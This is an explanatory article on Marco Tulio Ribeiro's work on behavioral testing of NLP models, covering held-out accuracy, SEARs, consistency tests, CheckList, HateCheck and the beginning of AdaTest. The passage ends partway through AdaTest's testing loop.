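# Marco Tulio Ribeiro on why held-out accuracy misleads and models need behavioral tests

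## Held-out accuracy and the first tests that went beyond it, 2016 to 2019

Marco Tulio Ribeiro is a machine-learning researcher who studies how people can find out what a trained model does well and badly. He earned his doctorate at the University of Washington under Carlos Guestrin and Sameer Singh, then joined Microsoft Research. He has since worked at Google DeepMind and at Microsoft AI, his affiliation in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025).

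Since the late 2010s, Ribeiro and several co-authors have argued that accuracy on data kept out of training, the usual score for a language model, overstates how well the model works and hides systematic failures. He proposes borrowing a method from software engineering and testing the model one skill at a time, using small tests whose expected results are known. These are called behavioral tests, or black-box tests, because the tester looks only at the model's outputs on chosen inputs.

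### Held-out accuracy and the complaints against it

Developers who build a model from labeled examples normally divide the examples into three sets. They train the model on the training set, compare versions and adjust settings on the validation set, and keep the test set aside until the end. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers the model gives on examples it did not train on. Strictly, it is measured on the test set, but many papers report accuracy on the validation set instead. A benchmark is a test set that many groups use to score and rank their models.

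The statistical case for this procedure is simple. For a model f and a test set S, the test error is the fraction of examples on which f(x) differs from the correct label y. The developer wants to know the error over the whole distribution D from which the examples came. If S is a random sample from D, and nobody has tuned the model to S, the test error is close to the error over D. With 10,000 examples, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way. But this guarantee applies only to D. Test examples usually come from the same collection effort as the training examples, so any habit of the people who collected them affects both sets.

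Critics of held-out accuracy make three separate complaints. The first is that it overstates how well a model will perform for users. The second is that a single score doesn't show where a model fails. A model can score 90% and still fail every question that contains a negation, provided such questions make up less than a tenth of the test set. The third is that accuracy ranks models in the wrong order. One complaint can be true without the others. For example, accuracy could overstate every model's performance and still rank the models correctly, just as a bathroom scale that adds two kilos to everybody still ranks people correctly by weight.

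Ribeiro's doubts about held-out accuracy go back at least to *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. The researchers warned that trust "cannot rely solely" on validation accuracy, and gave a case where it misranked two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The first scored 94.0% on held-out posts and the second 88.6%, but on web pages about the same subjects the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. The first classifier had learned words from message headers, such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training posts and almost always in those about atheism. The researchers had removed many such clues by hand from the second classifier's training data. This one pair, picked because the dataset had a known defect, proves that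 misranking can happen, but measuring how often it happens would require many models.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested a decade's worth of classifiers on new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They built the new sets from the original image sources, using the original labeling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The model with the best original ImageNet score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

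The order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, and on CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. The model that had ranked first on ImageNet came third and the one that had ranked fourth came first, but their new scores were the same to one decimal place.

The slopes help explain the drop. Recht and colleagues divided the gap between old and new error into three parts. An adaptivity gap arises when researchers tune their models to a test set they have used many times. A distribution gap arises when the new examples differ systematically from the old, and a generalization gap comes from chance in sampling. With 10,000 new images, chance could not explain a drop of 11 points. Tuning should have hurt the latest models most, since they came after the most tuning, but a slope above 1 means that the better models lost less.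 The remaining explanation was the distribution gap, meaning that the new images were slightly harder.

How much harder the new test images were depended on their selection frequency. Crowd workers looked at a grid of images and clicked those that showed, say, a goldfish; an image's selection frequency is the share of workers who clicked it. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of correctly labeled images. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set with an average selection frequency of 0.73 and by 3.2 points on the set averaging 0.85, but rose by 2.1 points on the set of most-selected images, which averaged 0.93. So a model has no single accuracy on ImageNet-like photographs for a test score to overstate.

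Part of the 11.8-point drop was also a statistical artifact. The test set that produced it was meant to match the original images in selection frequency, but ten or so workers per image are too few to estimate that frequency precisely. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to matching fair coins with two-headed ones by tossing each ten times. A few fair coins will come up heads every time and pass for two-headed, but they will usually show fewer heads in the next ten tosses. Similarly, candidate photographs from Flickr with a high measured frequency were often ordinary photographs that had scored well by chance. With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the supposedly matched ones. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain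 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop they started from.

The closest parallel for text is *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020). The team wrote new questions for SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model answers a question by marking a span of words in a Wikipedia paragraph, and ran more than 100 submitted models on them. The models were scored by F1, which measures word overlap between the marked span and the reference answers. They scored almost as well as before on new Wikipedia paragraphs, but lost an average of 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Members of the research team, who answered questions from the same sets, lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. A model's original score still predicted its new scores well.

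On this evidence, the complaint about level is right when the writers change, as they ordinarily do once a product is deployed. Held-out accuracy was then a poor estimate, though it was a fair one for more text of the same kind. The complaint about ranking has less support. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, a 2025 essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls rankings, rather than accuracy figures, the main scientific product of benchmarks, although it exempts the multi-task benchmarks now common for language models.

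Later work on language models gives mixed evidence on whether rankings hold when the test changes. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions of six benchmarks and found that 34 models scored lower but stayed in roughly the same order. However, the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and a ranking is unlikely to change much when scores are that far apart. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared models' rankings on commonsense benchmarks and practical tasks and found that models typically moved six or seven places.

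Neither an old total nor a new one tells a developer which inputs go wrong. Ribeiro's papers of 2018 and 2019 went after that.

### Rewording a question to find failures

*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains that held-out accuracy is "not sufficient" because training and test data come from the same source, while users write sentences very differently. Its method looks for small rewordings that keep an input's meaning but change the model's answer. In Ribeiro's later vocabulary this is an invariance test, which changes the input in a way that should leave the output the same. The method produces a short list of search-and-replace rules, which the paper abbreviates to SEARs.

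The first step is to generate paraphrases. A translation system turns an English sentence x into French and Portuguese, and then back into English. The way back offers many candidate sentences x′, each with a probability P(x′|x). Raw probabilities are not comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases has to divide its probability among them. The method therefore divides by the probability that the sentence comes back unchanged:

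S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

Suppose a paraphrase has probability 0.01. The semantic score S is 0.5 if the probability of reproducing the original sentence is 0.02, but only 0.025 if that probability is 0.4. The researchers used crowd workers' judgments to set the minimum S for equivalence at 0.0008, which is lenient enough that a paraphrase can be a thousand times less probable than the original and still pass.

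The second step is to run the model on the paraphrases. Any paraphrase that passes the threshold and changes the prediction is an "adversary". In the experiments, the researchers started only from inputs the model had answered correctly, so every changed prediction was a mistake.

Individual adversaries are too numerous and too specific for a developer to learn from, so the third step turns them into rules. If "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", the program proposes replacing "What" with "Which", then "What color" with "Which color", then more general versions that use a part of speech in place of a word, such as "What" followed by any noun. It keeps only rules that preserve meaning in at least 90% of their applications. Simply replacing "What" with "Which" fails this test because it also produces questions like "Which is he doing?".

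The fourth step picks a set R of at most B rules, where B is the number a person is willing to read. The aim is to make this sum over the validation examples as large as possible:

Σₓ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x))

Here r(x) is the sentence after the replacement, and SEA is 1 if the replacement produces an adversary and 0 otherwise. Each example counts only once, through its best rule, so a second rule that breaks the same examples adds little. At each step the program greedily adds the rule with the largest gain, which is proven to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best attainable total. Finally, a person discards the rules that change the meaning.

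The rule "color" → "colour" illustrates the whole procedure. A visual question answering model correctly answered "What color is the tray?" with "Pink", but answered "Green" when back-translation changed the question to "What colour is the tray?" The smallest edit separating the two questions gives the rule, which passes the filter because it preserves the meaning wherever it applies. Applied to the rest of the validation questions, it also changed the model's answer about the color of a jet from gray to blue. ("Which color" changed that answer too, so the two rules overlap in the greedy step.) In all, the British spelling flipped 2.2% of the answers that had been right. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect an American bias in data collection. If they are right, no test set from the same collection, however large, could have exposed the fault.

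The 2.2% flip rate may understate the rule's effect. Nie (2019), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, a Stanford reading-group post that shares its title with the paper, observes that the rate is a share of all correct answers and doesn't account for how many questions the rule changes. If only 2.2% of the questions contained the word "color", the rule would break every one of them. Nie also reports the group's more basic objection that linguists have no precise definition of sameness of meaning, so in practice "equivalent" means whatever crowd workers accept as equivalent.

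### Experts against the search program

To test whether people need such a program, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students, graduates and professors who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. For each task, participants had about 15 minutes to write replacement rules that preserved meaning but turned as many correct predictions as possible into wrong ones. They got immediate feedback on every attempt and could submit up to ten rules. The same people then judged 20 rules from the program and kept those they found equivalent, with at most ten counted.

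| Task | Correct answers flipped by experts' own rules | By program's rules, after vetting | By both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual question answering | 3.0% | 14.2% | 15.7% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 3.3% | 10.9% | 12.5% |

Vetting also took less time than invention, at 10.1 minutes against 16.9 for the visual task and 5.4 against 12.9 for sentiment. The comparison favors a machine in one respect, because search programs are good at counting flips over a whole dataset. In a separate experiment on single predictions, crowd workers found about as many adversaries as the program did, but often different ones. They restructured whole sentences and used what they saw in the picture, while the program made compact edits.

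The experts who vetted the rules accepted on average only 8.69 of the 20 visual rules, compared with 17.32 of the 20 sentiment rules. Users rejected, for example, a visual rule that replaced "on" with "in", turning "What is on the background?" into "What is in the background?". The semantic score had let it through because its penalty for a changed preposition is too small. Without the vetting, more than half of the reported visual "bugs" would have been doubtful.

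The team then tried to repair the models by data augmentation. They applied the rules that at least 20 of the experts had accepted, 4 for the visual task and 16 for sentiment, to the training examples, added the results to the training data and retrained. On validation examples that the models had previously got right, rewritten by the same rules, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for the visual model and from 12.6% to 3.4% for the sentiment model. Error on the ordinary validation data changed little, from 44.4% to 45.7% for the visual model and from 22.1% to 21.3% for the sentiment model, differences that retraining with another random seed could produce.

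The result has two limitations. The visual model got 44.4% of its four-way multiple-choice questions wrong before any rewording, so it is not an example of a highly accurate model with hidden flaws. Also, the same rules produced both the extra training examples and the examples used to measure the repair. The fall to 1.4% therefore shows that the model learned to tolerate four particular replacements, but not whether it became steadier under rewording in general.

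### Answers that contradict each other

*Are Red Roses Red?* (Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, 2019) examines a different kind of failure, in which a model's answers contradict each other. In its opening example, a model asked "How many birds?" about a photograph correctly answers "1". But it also answers "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" and "no" when asked whether there are any birds. Held-out accuracy scores each question separately, so it doesn't detect these contradictions. The paper measures consistency as how often a model that answers one question correctly also correctly answers a second question whose answer follows from the first.

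A program of grammatical rules writes the second questions. For pictures it produces three types, here following from "What room is this?" and the answer "bathroom":

- Logical equivalence restates the answer: "Is this a bathroom?", yes.
- A necessary condition asks for something that must hold if the answer does: "Is there a bathroom in the picture?", yes.
- Mutual exclusion asks about an alternative that the answer rules out: "Is this a kitchen?", no.

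The rules could derive at least one such question from 67.3% of the original visual examples. For SQuAD, where answers must be spans of text, the program instead puts the original answer into a new question that asks for part of the original one. For example, "When did Zhenjin die?", answered by 1285, becomes "Who died in 1285?" One model answered the first question correctly but answered the second with Kublai, Zhenjin's father.

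This kind of test works only if the second answer really follows from the first, so the researchers checked. They showed crowd workers the first question and its answer, but not the picture or paragraph, and asked them to answer the second question or abstain. For 100 generated visual questions, the workers answered 99%, and 97% of those answers were correct. Given unrelated questions about the same pictures, they answered only 13%. The figures for SQuAD were similar.

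Ribeiro and colleagues ran the test on seven models, three for images and four for text, whose average consistency ranged from 70.9% to 75.0%. The three visual models scored 87% to 92% on necessary conditions but 42.3%, 42.8% and 50.4% on mutual exclusion, where random guessing would score 50%. They did worst on questions such as "Are there 2 birds?", which add one to the true number. The most accurate of the three, which had a component built for counting, got only 22.4% of these right. Ribeiro and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which numbers appear in 12.3% of the answers but only 0.3% of the questions, so the models had learned to answer with numbers but had rarely needed to interpret one in a question. An overall accuracy of 65.2% does not reveal this kind of gap, which CheckList, published in 2020, was designed to find with a matrix of capabilities and test types.

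A general bias toward answering "yes" may explain some of the pattern. In the published examples the right answer is "yes" for equivalence and necessary conditions and "no" for mutual exclusion, so a model with that bias would do well on the first two and badly on the third without being confused about the subject of the questions. Such a bias would be unsurprising because, according to a finding the paper cites, answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time in an earlier version of the visual benchmark. It would still be a fault worth knowing about, but a shallower one than the lack of "real comprehension" that the paper infers from the scores.

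The paper also says, on thin evidence, that more accurate models are not necessarily more consistent, which would seem to support the complaint about ranking. Among the three visual models, the most accurate was also the most consistent, and the other two differed by 0.2 points. The four text models were within two points of one another.

### Training on the test

Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the models after adding one generated question for each training example that allowed it, then measured consistency on two sets of questions. The first set contained new questions generated by the same program. Crowd workers wrote the second set, which had 3,277 follow-up questions for pictures and 1,027 for text. They saw the original question and its answer, but not the picture or paragraph.

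| Model | Consistency on generated questions, before and after | On questions written by people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SAAA (pictures) | 72.7% → 94.4% | 73.0% → 75.6% |
| Count (pictures) | 75.0% → 94.1% | 73.8% → 77.3% |
| BAN (pictures) | 72.4% → 95.0% | 72.3% → 77.9% |
| bidaf (text) | 72.1% → 79.1% | 68.2% → 70.9% |
| bidaf+e (text) | 72.9% → 81.2% | 70.7% → 70.6% |
| rnet (text) | 70.9% → 79.8% | 66.5% → 68.1% |
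| mnem (text) | 72.2% → 81.5% | 68.7% → 73.9% |

In the first row, the model did equally well on both sets before retraining, so the questions written by people were no harder for it. After retraining, it had gained 21.7 points on the program's questions and 2.6 on those written by people, so roughly an eighth of the apparent improvement carried over. One text model gained nothing on the human-written questions. The workers had used negations, number words such as "one", comparatives, and common-sense inferences ("double decker" implies two levels), none of which the grammatical rules supplied.

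The 94.4% is also a held-out score. The model had never seen the test questions, but they came from the same source as its training questions, which is why Ribeiro distrusted held-out accuracy in the first place. A behavioral test is no longer a useful measurement once its generator has also supplied training data, so a developer needs questions from a separate source to check whether a repair worked. The paper acknowledges that augmentation may add new biases and can never cover every implication or phrasing. Ribeiro later tried to address this with AdaTest, by repairing a model in repeated rounds with new tests each time.

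The gains outside the generator's own questions were small but mostly real. On GQA, a separate benchmark with its own consistency measure, retraining raised the first model's consistency from 59.3% to 64.7% and lowered its accuracy by one point.

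## CheckList: testing one capability at a time, 2020

The rewording rules of 2018 and the consistency tests of 2019 each covered one kind of failure. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh (2020) introduced CheckList, which combines a general procedure for deciding what to test with a software tool for producing the test cases.

### The matrix and the three test types

A tester begins with a grid whose rows are capabilities, the skills a task requires. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten to start with: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms), robustness to typing errors, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom a pronoun refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. The columns are three types of test. These examples come from tests of Google's commercial system for sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive,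 negative or neutral:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labeled examples that check one behavior. "I didn't love the food", for instance, should come out as negative.
- An invariance test works like the rewording rules of 2018, except that the change need not be a paraphrase. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not affect its sentiment, but swapping locations changed 20.8% of Google's predictions.
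- A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction or to a known answer. Adding "You are lame." should not make a tweet more positive, but after such additions Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

The tester then works through the cells of the grid. A cell can hold several tests, or none if the combination makes no sense.

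CheckList takes its methods from software engineering. Black-box tests need only a program's outputs, so testers can run the same tests on a new version or a competitor's product. Minimum functionality tests are modeled on unit tests, which each check one small piece of a program. The other two types are modeled on metamorphic tests, which programmers use when they don't know the right output but know how two outputs should be related. For example, if all the roads are two-way, a route planner should find the same distance from A to B as from B to A, and a programmer can check this without knowing the distance.

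Invariance and most directional tests need no labels because they compare a model's answers to two versions of an input, without checking whether either answer is right. Testers can therefore use any collection of real text, such as the unlabeled airline tweets in the CheckList experiments. But a model can also pass when both answers are wrong, and one that calls every text negative passes every invariance test.

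### One test, from template to failure rate

Suppose the tester is working on the cell for negation and minimum functionality, and has thought of the sentence "I didn't love the food." The first step is to turn it into a template by replacing its variable parts with named slots:

I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.

Next, the tester makes a list of values for each slot. {NEGATION} can be "didn't" or "can't say I", {POS_VERB} can be "love" or "like", and {THING} can be "food", "flight" or "service". To lengthen the lists, the tool uses a language model to fill in a blank. For "I really ___ the flight", the model suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts these into positive, negative and neutral verbs.

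The tool then generates every combination. The short lists above give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, and lists of 20 values each would give 8,000. The tester labels them all at once, because any sentence built this way should be negative. Finally, the tool runs the model on the sentences and computes the failure rate:

failure rate = sentences not classified as negative / all sentences in the test

Google's system failed 76.4% of the cases in this test.

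### Results from 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment systems that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested versions of the language models BERT and RoBERTa that had been trained further on movie reviews. These scored 92.7% and 94.8% on held-out reviews. The table gives failure rates on five of the sentiment tests.

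| Example and expected answer | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." (positive or neutral) | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." (positive or neutral) | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." (negative) | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
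| "The company is Australian." (neutral) | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 94.6% | 81.8% |
| "This aircraft is not private." (neutral) | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |

Negation is the central case because it also has a held-out score. About 18% of the held-out movie-review sentences contain a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of these correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%. But when neutral words separated the negation from the positive word, as in the sentence about the pilot, BERT failed 74.0% of the cases and RoBERTa 30.2%. A developer who had only broken held-out accuracy down by topic would have missed these failures and concluded that both models could handle negation. Reviews that contain "not" usually have other clues to their sentiment, which the template sentences mostly lack, so a model can often classify a review correctly without identifying what the "not" applies to.

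The three commercial systems failed 98% to 100% of these cases. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since a system also fails this test if it answers "neutral", which BERT and RoBERTa seldom did. Even so, these two research models beat the commercial systems on almost every test that did not require a neutral answer, although they were trained on movie reviews and the tests were about airlines.

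In duplicate-question detection, a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT and RoBERTa had almost identical held-out accuracy on this task, 91.1% and 91.3%, both above the human score. But when the two questions differed only in "before" and "after", such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before or after 10pm, BERT failed 98.0% of the cases and RoBERTa failed 34.4%.

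For reading comprehension, the researchers tested a larger BERT model with an F1 score of 93.2 on SQuAD. They gave it passages like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time when the doctor was a woman, but wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time when the doctor was a man. The bias reversed with "secretary", where it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%.

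Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. The commercial systems passed a simple fairness test by rating sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral every time. BERT failed the test because it always rated these sentences negative for "black", "atheist", "gay" and "lesbian" and positive for "Asian" and "straight". Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the commercial systems are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". AdaTest, a later tool that uses a language model to help write tests, found failures on topics where models had passed CheckList's tests.

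### Faults in the tests themselves

BERT and RoBERTa failed most often on neutral sentences, partly because of how the researchers defined a neutral prediction. Both models were trained on movie reviews labeled only positive or negative, so neither had learned to answer "neutral". The researchers counted a prediction as neutral if the model gave "positive" a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, which models trained on two labels rarely do. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, ran the published sentiment tests on a BERT model trained on the same reviews and found that its average confidence was 97%. BERT's 94.6% failure rate on sentences like "The company is Australian" is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles vocabulary. The results for negated positive words don't have this problem, because the expected answer there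 is a label the models were trained on.

High confidence also weakens some of the directional tests. In one of them, "I used to think" is added to a statement, and the model passes if it doesn't become more confident. A model that is already almost certain can hardly fail, because its confidence has little room to rise. Luz de Araujo and Roth also object that these tests treat confidence as a measure of sentiment strength, when low confidence can just as well mean that a sentence is ambiguous.

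They also found a labeling mistake in the released duplicate-question tests. Pairs such as "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" were labeled "duplicate", although they ask different things. In the 2020 results, RoBERTa failed 100% of the cases in this test. If the researchers computed that figure with the wrong labels, RoBERTa got every case right. A labeling mistake in a template affects the whole test, not just one example as in an ordinary dataset.

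### Two user studies

Ribeiro and colleagues first took CheckList to the Microsoft team responsible for its sentiment system. The team already ran public benchmarks and its own test sets for things like negation and emojis, and added new examples whenever customers reported bugs. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and implemented about 20 with the researchers' help. Some were new to the researchers, such as hashtags that run words together ("#IHateYou") and implicit negation ("I wish it was good"). The team found many bugs it had not known about and planned to fix them. This is good evidence that its existing tests had missed problems, but without a comparison group, we can't separate the effect of CheckList from that of five hours of concentrated testing with expert help.

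The second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with at least intermediate experience in language processing had two hours, including instructions, to test BERT on detecting duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received the list of capabilities, and six received the list plus the template tool. All eighteen wrote only minimum functionality tests and rated each failure's severity from 1 to 5, where 3 meant a bug worth investigating and fixing.

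| Average per participant | Unaided | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of capabilities, a page of suggestions that needs no software, accounts for 3.3 of the 4.0 extra bugs found. The template tool multiplied the number of test cases by about 40 but raised the number of bugs found by only 0.7, less than the reported spread within the middle group (±1.7). With six people in each group, that 0.7 increase could easily be chance.

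Participants may exaggerate their own discoveries, but a new participant who had written no tests rated the bugs again and reached nearly the same totals. A "bug" here is a failed test, so people who write more tests have more chances to find one. But the number of tests doesn't explain the whole effect, because about 38% of the unaided group's tests revealed a bug worth fixing, compared with 54% in the group that had only the list.

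### HateCheck and other suites

*Beyond Accuracy* won the best-paper award at ACL (2020), the main conference in computational linguistics, and other researchers soon built test suites on the same plan. The most thorough of these early suites was *HateCheck*, for hate speech. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. The suite has 3,728 cases in 29 tests, 18 with hateful statements and 11 with harmless ones that resemble them, such as "No Muslim deserves to die."

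These contrasts revealed a failure that testing only hateful examples would have missed. Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, flagged 96.4% of the cases that express hate by negating something positive, but cleared only 3.8% of the non-hateful cases that negate something hateful. It also flagged most posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it, a mistake several interviewees had complained about. Röttger and colleagues warn, as the CheckList researchers did, that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness.

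Extending the idea to other languages proved harder than translating the sentences. CheckList's tool can choose between "a lawyer" and "an engineer", but according to *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023), it can't make several words agree with each other, as languages with richer grammar require. *XTREME-R* (2021) uses templates translated into 49 languages for $4,360, but three of its six tests use only male names to avoid separate templates for each gender. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapts the hate speech tests to ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. Native speakers wrote its 36,582 cases by hand. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applies the suite to an early version of ChatGPT.

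### The human effort, and when to stop

In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) used CheckList to test a Microsoft system that detects offensive content. Five annotators each wrote 18 to 25 templates, working independently from the same written guidelines. Five to seven templates took about an hour, and a whole set took between half a working day and two days. The annotators found it hard to invent templates from scratch.

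The results also depended on who wrote the templates. The same model failed 38.0% of the cases in one set and 20.1% in another, with the other three sets in between. Bhatt and colleagues add that testing has no natural stopping point, since a person can always write more templates, and a round that finds no bugs doesn't prove that none remain.

The complaint about effort is fairly easy to answer, since two days is not long to spend finding failures that a benchmark of 10,000 examples had not revealed, and a finished suite can be run again on every later model. The annotators also worked without seeing the model's responses, whereas the participants in Ribeiro's study could try out ideas as they went. *Multilingual CheckList* (2022) automates some of the labor with a program that extracts templates in a new language from translated examples. A person then corrects the templates. The spread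 from 20% to 38% is harder to answer, because it means that a failure rate depends on the templates as well as the model. The rate is useful for comparing two models on the same set of templates, but not as a grade for one model.

### Training on the tests

The obvious way to fix a failure is data augmentation with more sentences from the same templates. Bhatt and colleagues retrained their model on its original 481,000 examples plus about 50,000 from the first template set. Its failure rate on unused sentences from that set fell from 38.0% to 4.0%. On the four sets by other annotators, it fell by 7 to 23 percentage points, while F1 on the benchmark stayed near 80. When they repeated this with each of the other sets, the failure rate fell in all 20 comparisons between different sets.

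This evidence is incomplete because the annotators wrote only offensive examples, so a model could improve on every set by learning to flag short, template-like sentences. The steady benchmark score suggests that the model didn't start flagging ordinary text, but only harmless contrasting examples like those in HateCheck could rule out this shortcut.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, tested how far such training generalizes by leaving out parts of HateCheck and training BERT on the rest. BERT improved on a left-out test if it had seen related ones, but not when they left out a whole class of tests, such as everything about negation. Its performance on ordinary hate speech data got worse.

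Their 2023 study did the same with CheckList's own suites. In one experiment, they further trained a SQuAD model on the reading comprehension tests alone. It then passed the tests almost perfectly, but the share of ordinary SQuAD questions it answered exactly right fell from 84.58% to 3.82%. The researchers found such models answering with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing. These answers pass an invariance test because they stay the same when the question changes.

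Mixing ordinary examples into the second round of training largely prevented this collapse, and 83.41% of answers were then exact. The next table shows how far the gains from this mixed training spread. Each score is the harmonic mean of the pass rate on the tests and the score on ordinary held-out data, an average that drops sharply if either one is low.

| Task | Before training on tests | Tests seen in training | Left-out tests | Left-out capabilities |
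|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

Even in the column for tests seen in training, the sentences were new to the model. A developer who looked only at that column would report gains of about 20 points on all three tasks. For reading comprehension, almost none of the gain carried over to a test the model had not trained on. The results fit those of Bhatt and colleagues, whose five template sets covered much the same capabilities and who also kept the original data in the training set. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioral tests for now, though they think better methods might make it worthwhile. A developer who does it anyway should hold out whole capabilities, not just individual sentences.

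### Artificial sentences and real use

Another objection is that template sentences are unlike what users write. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) raise it about tests of social bias in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*; Singh also co-wrote CheckList. Templates tend to be very short and express a single idea, and small wording changes can reverse the result. With the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", a language model associated 21.7% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 66.5%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered the figure to 6.1%. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports consistent findings for a wider set of models.

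The lists of slot values matter as much as the wording. If a model handles "didn't" correctly but not "can't say I", a test with just those two phrases gives a failure rate of 50%. Adding three more phrases that the model fails on raises the rate to 80%, although the model hasn't changed.

A failure rate also doesn't tell a developer how often users will meet the failure. That depends on two numbers:

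share of all inputs affected = share of inputs with the pattern × failure rate on the pattern

CheckList measures how often a model fails on a kind of input, but not how common that input is. For interrupted negation, the held-out data allow a rough estimate of how common it is. BERT got 8.5% of the movie-review sentences with a negation wrong. If it got 74% of those with neutral words in the middle wrong, as it did in the test, such sentences can make up at most 8.5 / 74, or about 11%, of the sentences with a negation, and so at most about 2% of all the sentences.

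Ribeiro and colleagues reply that invariance and directional tests can start from real text, so only the change is artificial. Röttger and colleagues checked their templates by asking annotators to flag unrealistic cases. Annotators flagged 23 of the 3,901 candidates, none of them more than once. But a realistic sentence can still be one that hardly anyone writes.

Some failures matter even if the sentences that cause them are rare. A sentiment system that can't interpret "The food is not poor" lacks a skill its buyers would take for granted, and the Microsoft team, which knew its customers, thought the bugs it found were worth fixing. But developers should not read failure rates on these tests as error rates in use. To estimate those, they need a representative sample of real inputs, and the paper presents CheckList as a complement to benchmarks, not a replacement.

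## AdaTest: writing tests with a language model, 2022 to 2023

CheckList gives testers a grid of capabilities and a tool for generating sentences in bulk, but a person still has to think of each kind of sentence to test. According to the announcement of Ribeiro's NLP Summit talk, *Adaptive Testing of NLP models*, the method's biggest barriers are human effort and creativity. Automatic methods such as the 2018 rewording rules take less effort, but without a person to supply the right answers, they mostly detect inconsistency.

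*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, short for adaptive testing, in which a language model writes the tests and a person decides which are valid. Scott Lundberg was then Ribeiro's colleague at Microsoft Research.

### The testing loop

As in CheckList, a test is an input plus an expectation about the output. The expectation can be loose, for instance that a sentence should not come out as negative. Each test also gets a failure score, which in this example is the probability the model gives to "negative". The user starts with a few tests on a topic, and the loop runs as follows:

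1. The program puts about seven existing tests into a prompt as a list. It favors tests that the model fails or nearly fails and places them last, where they influence the language model most. It also avoids tests that resemble each other.
2. OpenAI's GPT-3 continues the list, usually 25 to 150 separate times, adding one new test each time.
3. The program runs the target model, the one under test, on the new sentences and sorts them by failure score.
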